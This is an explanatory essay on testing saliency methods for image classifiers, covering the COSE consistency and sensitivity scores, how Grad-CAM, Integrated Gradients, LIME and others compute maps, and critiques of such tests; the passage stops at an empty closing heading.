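# Consistency and sensitivity as tests of saliency methods, and whether saliency explains transformers better than convolutional networks

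## What a saliency map is and why it is hard to check

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or region of the picture by its importance to the classifier's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture. A saliency method, or attribution method, is the procedure that produces the map. People have used saliency maps to inspect medical diagnoses made by neural networks and to find out whether a classifier had picked up a bias from its training data.

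Researchers rarely know what the correct map would be, so they test saliency methods indirectly. Two of the tests are consistency (the map should stay the same when the prediction does) and sensitivity (the map should change when the prediction changes). In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) combined the two in a single score and reported that most saliency methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks, the older kind of image classifier. Later comparisons have had mixed results.

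In symbols, a saliency method is a function Φ that takes a classifier f and an image x and returns a map M:

$$\Phi(f, x) = M$$

For an image m pixels high and n pixels wide, M is an m × n array of numbers between 0 and 1. The map can change if the image or the classifier changes, or if the same classifier is used at an earlier point in its training. Most methods also require the user to pick a class, because in a picture of a cat and a dog, different pixels raise the scores for "cat" and "dog". Users usually pick the class that the classifier predicted.

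Daroya and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to tell apart the birds in CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 species. For one photograph, the method Grad-CAM gave its high scores to the bird's chest. When they mirrored the photograph, the high scores moved with the chest. For the same network, two other methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided IG, marked specific details where Grad-CAM marked a broad area.

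### How the seven methods compute a map

Grad-CAM, the first of the seven methods in the COSE study, starts from feature maps. A convolutional network passes the image through many layers, and each layer produces a stack of grids, the feature maps, in which a high value means that some pattern is present at that place. In early layers the patterns are edges and colours; in late layers they are closer to parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because it combines these high-level patterns with a record of where they occur, which any fully connected layers after it lose. The method first computes one weight for each feature map:

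$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the classifier's score for class c (before the step that turns scores into probabilities), $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the class score would rise if that one value rose slightly. The weight is the average of these rates over the grid. The saliency map is then a weighted sum of the feature maps:

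$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because the places with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen object. The result has the same resolution as the feature maps, 14 by 14 in the VGG networks of that time, so software enlarges it to fit over the image using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values.

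Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so the area that a pattern fills affects its weight. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) points out that if a picture contains several birds, or if different parts of one bird activate different feature maps, the feature maps with smaller footprints fade from the result. Grad-CAM++ therefore drops the negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum that compensates for footprint size. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that this amounts to ordinary Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. The same paper notes that some software already computes Grad-CAM this way under the same name, so two studies that report "Grad-CAM" results may have used different formulas.

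The other five methods score pixels, or patches of pixels, directly, without a chosen inner layer. The obvious way is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which this fails. The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because x increased from 0 to 2.

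Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, for which they use a black image, to the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With any number of pixels, the scores likewise add up to the whole change, F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Because the integral is multiplied by the pixel's distance from the baseline, a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black, however much the classifier depends on it. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number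 of steps, 25 in Daroya and colleagues' experiments.

BlurIG and Guided IG also sum gradients, but along different paths. BlurIG progressively blurs the image instead of fading it to black. Guided IG chooses its path as it goes, at each step changing the pixels to which the output is least responsive, to keep noise out of the sum.

The plain gradient tends to be noisy in deep networks. SmoothGrad computes it for many copies of the image (50 in the COSE study), each with random noise added, and averages the results.

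LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so it runs the same way on any network. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and makes many copies of the image with some of the patches hidden. Daroya and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each image. LIME records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each patch's coefficient in the linear model is its importance.

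These procedures measure different quantities. Grad-CAM combines late features according to their effect on the score, Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the outputs for a black image and the real one, and LIME estimates how much hiding a patch would lower the score. So two correctly computed maps of the same bird can disagree, and the disagreement alone does not prove that either method is broken.

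### How the four networks process an image

Daroya and colleagues applied the methods to two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so their values depend on increasingly large areas of the image. The network also reduces the resolution in stages. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, borrows several features from transformers, including larger filters. By the last stage, both networks have divided the height and width of the image by 32, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. They then average each feature map over all 49 positions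 and compute the class scores from the averages.

A transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Through attention, each token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. In ViT-B/16 the patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and any patch can exchange information with any other in every layer. ViT-B/16 also has a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image but gathers information from the patches through attention. The final layer computes the class scores from this token alone. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), who benchmarked saliency methods on both kinds of network in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, regard the class token as one of the features that break the assumptions behind Grad-CAM.

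Cheng and colleagues (2025), who developed a saliency method for transformers, note that a ViT does not pool all positions at the end as a convolutional network does, so the patch tokens from its last layer have no influence on the prediction. Their gradients are zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed from them would be blank. The user has to take the map from before the last attention step, discard the class token, and arrange the remaining 196 tokens back into a 14 by 14 grid.

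Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. It shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and it merges neighbouring patches between stages. It has no class token. Instead, it averages its final tokens, which form a 7 by 7 grid, the same size as the final feature map of ResNet-50.

For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, Daroya and colleagues use the layers suggested for each network in the documentation of the Python package pytorch-grad-cam. Its *Introduction* lists the layers for ResNet-50, ViT and Swin-T, and its *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* covers ConvNeXt.

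| Backbone | Kind | What the class scores come from | Where Grad-CAM reads the map | Grid for a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | average over all positions | last block of the last stage | 7 × 7 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | average over all positions | last block of the last stage | 7 × 7 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | class token only | first normalization layer of the last block | 14 × 14 |
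| Swin-T | transformer | average over all positions | first normalization layer of the last block | 7 × 7 |

*The Weighting Game* (2022), another comparison of saliency methods, made the same choices for ResNet-50, Swin-T and a ViT with larger patches. These choices are conventions, since the Grad-CAM formula doesn't specify them. The package's own documentation isn't consistent either. For a larger Swin model, the recipes page uses the normalization layer after the last block instead of the one at the start of that block.

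A cell in the 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a bird's whole head may fit inside it. A cell in ViT-B/16's grid covers a quarter of that area, and this difference alone may affect how a map scores in a test. Integrated Gradients instead scores each of the 50,176 pixels separately on all four networks.

### Why there is usually no correct map

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "gull" and the saliency map is brightest on the water behind the bird. The saliency method could be faulty, or it could be correctly showing that the classifier relies on water because gulls appeared over water in its training photographs. The photograph and the label aren't enough to tell which. Having an annotator outline the gull doesn't help, because the outline only shows where the bird is, and we need to know what the network used.

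Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate Integrated Gradients. They could not think of an experiment that would separate the faults of a method from the faults of the model or the side effects of altering the image. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the method marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect, and they allow that the leaf may have contributed to the prediction. They instead wrote down axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. This avoids the problem of measurement, but showing that a method satisfies the axioms does not establish whether a given map is useful.

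In some cases the correct map is known, but researchers have to construct them. Daroya and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers reassigned a dataset's labels so that they depended only on one alteration of the image. A network that learns to predict those labels must be using the alteration, so a correct map has to mark it. Daroya and colleagues object that such constructions do not represent how networks are ordinarily used on natural photographs. That is fair, but if a method fails where the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Nishankar and colleagues find that ground truth free of human judgement hardly exists outside synthetic data.

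Researchers therefore use indirect tests for natural photographs. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, caution that these tests often rest on intuition, just as the saliency methods do. A method does well on a consistency test if it produces similar maps for an image and an altered copy that the classifier assigns to the same class. It does well on a sensitivity test if it produces different maps when the predicted classes differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use the name Sensitivity for something else, an axiom that a feature must get a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the prediction. Faithfulness tests measure how well a map reflects what the output depends on, usually by removing the highest-scoring parts of the image and measuring how far the class score falls. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) calls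 feature removal the most popular approach. Localization tests measure how well the high scores fall on the object that an annotator has marked. In tests of human judgement, people use the maps for tasks such as telling a stronger network from a weaker one, as in the studies by Selvaraju and colleagues.

Each kind of test has a weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that removing pixels may lower the class score simply because the network was not trained on pictures altered in this way. Localization tests penalize the map of the gull and the water even if the map is accurate. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, which Fresz and colleagues give as a reason for caution with user studies.

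### Changing the image or the model

Consistency and sensitivity both require a pair of maps. To get the second map, a researcher can change the image or change the model, and in either case the predicted class may stay or change. This gives four situations:

| | The prediction stays | The prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The image changes** | the maps should match (consistency) | the maps should differ (sensitivity) |
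| **The model changes** | not scored in COSE | the maps should differ (sensitivity) |

Daroya and colleagues mirrored, rotated, brightened or blurred the image, among other changes. To vary the model, they saved copies of the network during training and compared the maps from these copies with the map from the final network. Other studies test fewer of the cases in the table. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026), for example, computes all its scores on pairs of images for which the prediction stays the same.

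Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of Implementation Invariance is the closest thing to a rule for how a saliency map should behave when the model changes but its prediction doesn't. Under this axiom, two networks that give equal outputs for all possible inputs should receive identical maps, even if they are built differently. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because it uses only the gradients of the function that the network computes. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee it because it uses an inner layer. But the axiom applies only when the networks agree on every input, not just on one photograph. Two classifiers may both label a bird "cardinal", one because of the crest and the other because of the red plumage, and then two different maps would both be right.

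## Consistency when the prediction stays the same

When a classifier gives an image and an altered copy the same label, Daroya and colleagues expect the two saliency maps to match. What counts as a match depends on the alteration. Photometric transformations, such as a change of contrast, alter the colours of a picture but leave everything in its place, so the map should stay as it is (invariance). Geometric transformations, such as a flip or a rotation, move the contents of the picture, so the map should move with them (equivariance). If h is a photometric transformation, g is a geometric one, and the predicted class stays the same, then the requirement is

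$$\Phi(f, x) = \Phi(f, h(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(f, x) = g^{-1}\big(\Phi(f, g(x))\big)$$

Here g⁻¹ undoes the transformation. For a mirrored bird, the software mirrors the new map back before comparing it with the original. Consistency is the average similarity over all such pairs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \left[ \sum_{(x,h)} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\Phi(f,x), \Phi(f,h(x))\big) + \sum_{(x,g)} \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\Phi(f,x), g^{-1}(\Phi(f,g(x)))\big) \right]$$

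The sums run over the pairs of image and transformation that leave the predicted class unchanged, and N is the number of these pairs. SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how similar two images are and equals 1 if they are identical.

The two labels have to agree for the formula to include a pair, but they don't have to be correct. If a network labels a tern "gull" both before and after a blur, the pair counts, even if the network's confidence fell from 99 to 40 per cent. Each network keeps its label on different pictures, so the formula averages over a different set of pairs for each network. If a network's predictions change easily, many of the difficult pairs drop out of its average.

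### The thirteen transformations

| Transformation | Type | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, upside down | geometric | on or off |
| Flip, left to right | geometric | on or off |
| Horizontal shift | geometric | −32 to 32 pixels |
| Vertical shift | geometric | −32 to 32 pixels |
| Rotation | geometric | −135 to 135 degrees |
| Automatic contrast | photometric | on or off |
| Equalization | photometric | on or off |
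| Blur | photometric | on or off |
| Smoothing | photometric | on or off |
| Brightness | photometric | −0.99 to 0.99 |
| Colour | photometric | −0.99 to 0.99 |
| Contrast | photometric | −0.99 to 0.99 |
| Sharpness | photometric | −0.99 to 0.99 |

Most of these transformations come from TrivialWideAugment, a method that varies training images by applying one random alteration at a random strength. Daroya and colleagues removed alterations they considered unnatural, such as shearing, and added the flips. For the evaluation, they applied every type of transformation to the test images, using six random strengths for each type that has a range.

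They call the set natural. That description fits the satellite images in EuroSAT, one of their five datasets, much better than it fits photographs of birds, because a satellite image has no right way up and a photographer seldom sees a bird upside down or rotated by 135 degrees.

Daroya and colleagues also used the transformations in training, choosing a type and a strength at random each time. They did this because earlier tests had altered images in ways the network had not been trained on. For such images, they argue, it is hard to justify expecting the map either to change or to stay the same. But if a network has been trained on rotated birds, they expect it to process a rotated bird as it did in training.

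Unlike a flip, some of the transformations can't be fully undone. A shift of 32 pixels pushes a seventh of a 224-pixel image out of the frame, and a rotation by 45 degrees cuts off the corners, which make up about 17 per cent of the area. Reversing the transformation on the map does not recover scores for parts the network never received, and the formula does not correct for the missing scores. Even a perfect method would score a little below 1 on these pairs, unless the missing parts had no importance.

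### A rotated bird and four other cases

In the supplement to their paper, Daroya and colleagues show five pictures with their maps before and after a transformation. One is a bird from CUB200 that they rotated without changing the network's prediction. The other pictures come from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Caltech101 (everyday objects and animals), Oxford102 (flowers) and EuroSAT. The consistency values are:

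| Picture | Change | BlurIG | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Guided IG | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | rotation | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Caltech101 | vertical shift | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Oxford102 | brightness | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
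| EuroSAT | upside-down flip | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

For the rotated bird, the values range from 0.47 for Integrated Gradients to 0.92 for Grad-CAM++. Part of this gap probably comes from the texture of the maps. If the broad patch in a Grad-CAM++ map shifts by a few pixels, most of it still overlaps with its original position, but the same shift can completely separate the fine details in an Integrated Gradients map from theirs.

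The flipped satellite image is a cleaner test because a flip loses no pixels and the software can reverse it exactly. Integrated Gradients still reaches only 0.27 and SmoothGrad 0.12, so lost corners can't explain these low values. Either the methods are unstable or the network responds to different details in the flipped image. SmoothGrad's values range from 0.12 to 0.84, and each comes from a single image, so no one value is strong evidence.

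Grad-CAM had the highest average consistency over the whole experiment. The strength of a geometric transformation made little difference to the scores. The strength of a photometric transformation did matter, but Daroya and colleagues contradict themselves about how, writing in the text that consistency falls as the transformations get stronger and in the figure caption that it rises. They recommend that developers treat the two types of transformation as separate problems, but the formula above pools them in one average.

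### When the network changes but its outputs do not

Consistency can also be tested by changing the network in a way that keeps its outputs the same and checking whether the map changes. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of Implementation Invariance requires identical maps for networks that give the same output for every possible input. They point out that a network may have more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training from different random starting values can produce different weights that compute the same function. They consider it undesirable for the map to depend on which of these weights training produced.

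Gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the same whether one computes it directly or multiplies the derivatives of the layers in between. Integrated Gradients, BlurIG and Guided IG inherit this property. LIME has it because it uses only the model's outputs, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the axiom. Of the methods in the COSE study, only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ lack this guarantee, although Grad-CAM was the most consistent.

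Sundararajan and colleagues show how a method can fail with two small networks:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer brackets are equal. If x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. The networks therefore give the same output for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks.

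DeepLIFT, an older method not included in the COSE study, replaces each gradient with a ratio of changes between the baseline and the input, and multiplies these ratios layer by layer. In f, the expression inside the outer brackets rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and the scores are again 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inner expression rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. The scores depend on how the function is written because the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general.

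A trained ResNet-50 and a trained ViT-B/16 almost never give the same output for every image, so the axiom implies nothing about how a convolutional network's saliency maps should compare with a transformer's.

### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input and the network together, so that the two changes cancelled out. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If a neuron in that layer has weights w and bias b, and m is the constant added to the input, the new bias is

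$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T} m$$

Everything after this step is the same as before. The weights, predictions and gradients don't change, so Kindermans and colleagues require that the saliency map not change either. They call this property input invariance.

A single neuron with two input pixels is enough to see what happens. Suppose its weights are 3 and 2 and its bias is −1. For the pixels (1, 0.5) the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 3. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives (0, −0.5), and the formula raises the bias to 4. The output is then 3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5) + 4, which is 3 again. The methods give the two pixels these scores:

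| Method | Original neuron | Shifted neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (3, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

For the shifted neuron, gradient times input assigns zero attribution to the pixel that mattered most. Integrated Gradients fails in the same way with a baseline of zeros but passes with a black image as the baseline, because the shift moves black from 0 to −1 along with every other pixel value.

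The experiment with digits had the same result. The plain gradient passed, and so did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods that trace the patterns that activate a network's neurons. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (which sends the output score backwards through the network) and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros all failed. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it was applied to.

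Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can still fail when the shift differs between pixels. Suppose only the first of the two pixels shifts by −1. The darkest value in the data is now −1, so a uniformly black baseline is (−1, −1), and Integrated Gradients gives scores of (3, 3) instead of (3, 1). Kindermans and colleagues produced this effect on images of digits by adding a checkered pattern to the input. They also calculated a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit, and kept it within 0.3 of zero so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution passed, because it estimates its reference point from how the pixel values vary together, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

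Some of these may not be failures. In the shifted encoding, zero means white, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros correctly divides up the difference between the image and a white picture. This is a different comparison from the one it made before the shift. The warning is still fair, because the user has to choose the baseline and the method does not determine which choice is right.

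Daroya and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with black baselines and SmoothGrad with plain gradients, and both pass the uniform shift test. Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it should also pass because it uses the values and gradients of a late layer, which are the same in both networks.

### Same class, different evidence

In the shift test, the two networks do the same computation by construction. A consistency test on photographs has no such guarantee, and the argument for it needs more steps:

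1. A saliency map shows what the classifier relied on in the image.
2. If the classifier assigns the same class to an image and its altered copy, it relied on the same evidence both times.
3. The alteration leaves this evidence in place or moves it in a known way.
4. Therefore the maps should match once the alteration has been undone, and a method whose maps don't match is at fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found similar premises behind tests of explanations for language models. The "Prediction Assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The "Model Assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

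The opening premise is only roughly true of some methods. Integrated Gradients multiplies the network's gradients by each pixel's distance from black. Equalizing a photograph changes these distances by different amounts in different places, so the map may change even if the gradients do not.

The larger difficulty is the assumption that a network predicting the same class is relying on the same evidence. Suppose a network labels a photograph of two dogs "dog", and the saliency map marks both animals. If one dog is close to the left edge, a shift of 32 pixels can push most of it out of the frame. The label is still "dog", but the network can now rely only on the other animal. A correct map has to change, which lowers the consistency score. Blurring can also change the evidence without changing the label. If it erases the pattern of a bird's feathers, the network may still recognize the species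 by its outline.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection about language models. A classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few labels, so an unchanged label is weak evidence that the calculation stayed the same. With two classes, even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. By that measure, CUB200, with 200 species, is a stricter test than CIFAR-10, with ten classes. Even when the labels don't match by luck, the calculation may have changed, because a network may have several valid ways to reach the same answer.

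To show that the problem is real, Ju and colleagues built a model whose evidence they could observe without a saliency method. Its first stage selects some of the words in a text, and its second stage classifies the text from those words alone. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the first stage selected 20 per cent of the words and the model was 85.6 per cent accurate. The researchers then replaced words with synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10 per cent of the words replaced, the model selected none of the same words as before in 31.8 per cent of the reviews, counting synonyms as the same word. With 20 per cent replaced, this happened in 50.5 per cent of the reviews.

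In these cases the evidence had certainly changed, because the classifier received no other words. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens to photographs under ordinary transformations. Ju and colleagues searched for the worst replacements, whereas Daroya and colleagues applied flips and blurs without choosing them for their effect on the maps.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing saliency methods on models that have been made more robust, so that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning. Training on the transformations partly achieves this. They also suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, because the reasoning behind them is more random, but the consistency formula does not exclude them.

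Some definitions of stability are worded to avoid the objection. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one under which a stable explanation changes little when unimportant features vary slightly. That would exempt the example of the two dogs, since the dog on the left was important. But to apply the definition, a tester has to know already which features are unimportant, which the saliency map was supposed to show.

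### Restricting the test to exact symmetries

One reply is to run the test only where the network cannot treat the image and its copy differently. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider networks that are exactly invariant under a group of transformations, which means that f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation g in the group. The whole output has to stay the same, including the probabilities. For saliency maps they measure

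$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big(\Phi(f, gx),\; g\,\Phi(f, x)\big)$$

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group and s is cosine similarity, which equals 1 if two maps are the same up to a positive factor. The formula is close to consistency, except that it transforms the original map forward instead of turning the new one back.

One of the groups consists of cyclic shifts of clothing pictures from the FashionMNIST dataset. Pixels that leave the picture on one side reappear on the other, so no pixels are lost.

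For plain gradients, a short calculation shows that the map must follow the image. Let P be the matrix that rearranges the pixels, so that f(Px) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

$$P^{T} \nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$$

P only rearranges pixels, so its transpose reverses the rearrangement, and ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x). This means the gradient map of the shifted image is the shifted gradient map.

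Implementation Invariance leads to the same conclusion for other methods. If f(Px) = f(x) for every x, then "shift the image and apply f" is the same function as f, so a method that satisfies the axiom must give both the same map. If the method also doesn't depend on how the pixels are numbered, its map must move with the image. This argument doesn't need the same-evidence premise.

For methods that use a baseline, Crabbé and van der Schaar can guarantee equivariance only if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. Integrated Gradients qualifies because its black baseline stays black when flipped or shifted. Gradient SHAP does not qualify because it draws its baselines at random. In the experiments, its maps changed for pictures of clothes even when the network's probability stayed exactly the same. The guarantee also requires that the transformation only rearrange pixels. Of Daroya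 and colleagues' thirteen transformations, only the two flips strictly meet this requirement. The shifts cut off an edge of the image, most rotations blend neighbouring pixels, and the eight photometric transformations change the pixel values.

None of the four networks in the COSE study is exactly symmetric either. Their design doesn't guarantee the same output when a bird is mirrored. They also divide the image into a fixed grid of patches or reduce its resolution in fixed steps, so a shift of a few pixels changes what falls into each cell. Training on the transformations makes the networks approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether approximate invariance is good enough, and their result is the most serious problem for consistency scores on ordinary networks.

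They replaced the pooling step that made their convolutional network exactly invariant, and trained the new network on randomly shifted copies of the data. Its predictions were almost invariant to shifts, but its saliency maps no longer shifted reliably with the image. They saw the same effect in networks for colour photographs whose design favours invariance to rotations and reflections but does not enforce it. During training, these networks' predictions stayed nearly invariant, but their gradients became much less equivariant.

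This is possible because a small change to a function can greatly change its slope. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function of one variable changes its output by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10. A network can therefore give nearly the same probabilities for a bird and its mirror image while its gradients at the two images differ widely, and a method that computes these gradients accurately will get a low consistency score. The values of 0.27 and 0.12 for the flipped satellite image may have this cause. If so, they reflect how sharply the network's gradients vary, which may well depend on the network's design, more than any fault in Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad.

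A developer could also raise the score artificially. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that averaging an explanation over all the transformations in a group makes it invariant. The equivalent for a saliency map is to compute maps for many transformed copies of the input, reverse the transformation on each map and average the results. They advise doing this only if the network itself is invariant. Otherwise, the average hides real differences in how the network responds to the copies.

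### Scaling the change in the map

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reply to the objection differently in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They accept that a map should change if the network reaches the same label through a different computation, and ask whether the map changed more than the computation did.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. (Other researchers use Max-Sensitivity, which is also based on the largest change in the map under small changes to the input.) Agarwal and colleagues started from this ratio but object that it assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles, then moved some of the points slightly. All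 the moved points kept their predicted class, but for some, the network's internal values ended up close to those of the opposite class.

They therefore divide by the change inside the network. Relative representation stability is

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{L_x - L_{x'}}{L_x} \right\|_p,\; \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

Here e is the explanation, L is the list of values in a hidden layer, and x′ ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted class. The double bars with the subscript p measure the overall size of a list of changes, and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high value means an unstable explanation. Relative input stability instead divides by the relative change in the input, and relative output stability divides by the change in the class scores before they become probabilities.

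Suppose the map of the two dogs changes by 80 per cent. If the hidden layer also changes by 80 per cent, the ratio is 1, and the map has changed only as much as the network. If the hidden layer changes by 1 per cent, the ratio is 80, and the method looks unreliable.

Agarwal and colleagues tried the measures on tabular data about credit applicants, criminal defendants and adults with a known income. For each dataset they took 100 test cases, made 50 slightly altered copies of each, and compared six methods with a random assignment of importance. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best, by an average of 12.7 per cent across the datasets and the variants of representation stability.

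The measure is harder to apply to images because its numerator divides by the original scores. These are often exactly zero in a saliency map, for example where Grad-CAM has removed the negative values, and the formula guards only its denominator against zeros. The user also has to pick a hidden layer, and no layer of ResNet-50 corresponds to a particular layer of ViT-B/16, so a ratio of 3 in one network and 5 in the other could reflect the choice of layers. Relative stability is therefore better suited to comparing methods on one network than to comparing networks.

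### A map that never changes

A saliency method that returned the same uniform grey map for every image and every classifier would score perfectly on each photometric transformation, because the maps before and after would be identical and their SSIM would be 1. It would also pass both flips. Its relative stability would be 0, the best possible value, because the numerator would always be zero.

A method that always draws a round bright spot in the middle of the picture does just as well, and its map stays consistent under rotations too. Among Daroya and colleagues' transformations, only the shifts would lower its score. A simple filter that traces the outlines in a photograph would follow the bird even when the picture shifts, without using the classifier. For this reason, some researchers randomize a network's parameters to see whether the map changes. A map can thus score high on consistency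 without containing any information about the classifier. Daroya and colleagues also require the map to change when the prediction does.

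## Sensitivity when the prediction changes

Daroya and colleagues expect a saliency map to change when altering an image changes the network's label. They give an example using a photograph of a flamingo from Caltech101 and Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50. For one altered copy, the network kept the label "flamingo" and the map changed little. For another, the network switched to "ibis" and the high scores were distributed differently across the image.

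In their experiments, a prediction can change for three reasons. A photometric transformation h may change the label, and so may a geometric transformation g. An earlier version f′ of the network, saved during training, may also classify the original image differently from the final network. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity of the maps over all these pairs:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{K} \left[ \sum_{(x,h)} d\big(\Phi(f,x), \Phi(f,h(x))\big) + \sum_{(x,g)} d\big(\Phi(f,x), g^{-1}(\Phi(f,g(x)))\big) + \sum_{(x,f')} d\big(\Phi(f,x), \Phi(f',x)\big) \right]$$

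Here d is 1 minus the SSIM of the two maps, so identical maps add 0 and unrelated maps add nearly 1. The sums include only the K pairs for which the predicted class changes.

Every pair has the same weight in the average, so the mix of saved versions and altered images depends on how easily the network's labels change. If a network keeps its labels under almost every flip and blur, its sensitivity score comes mostly from the saved versions.

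### Other uses of the word

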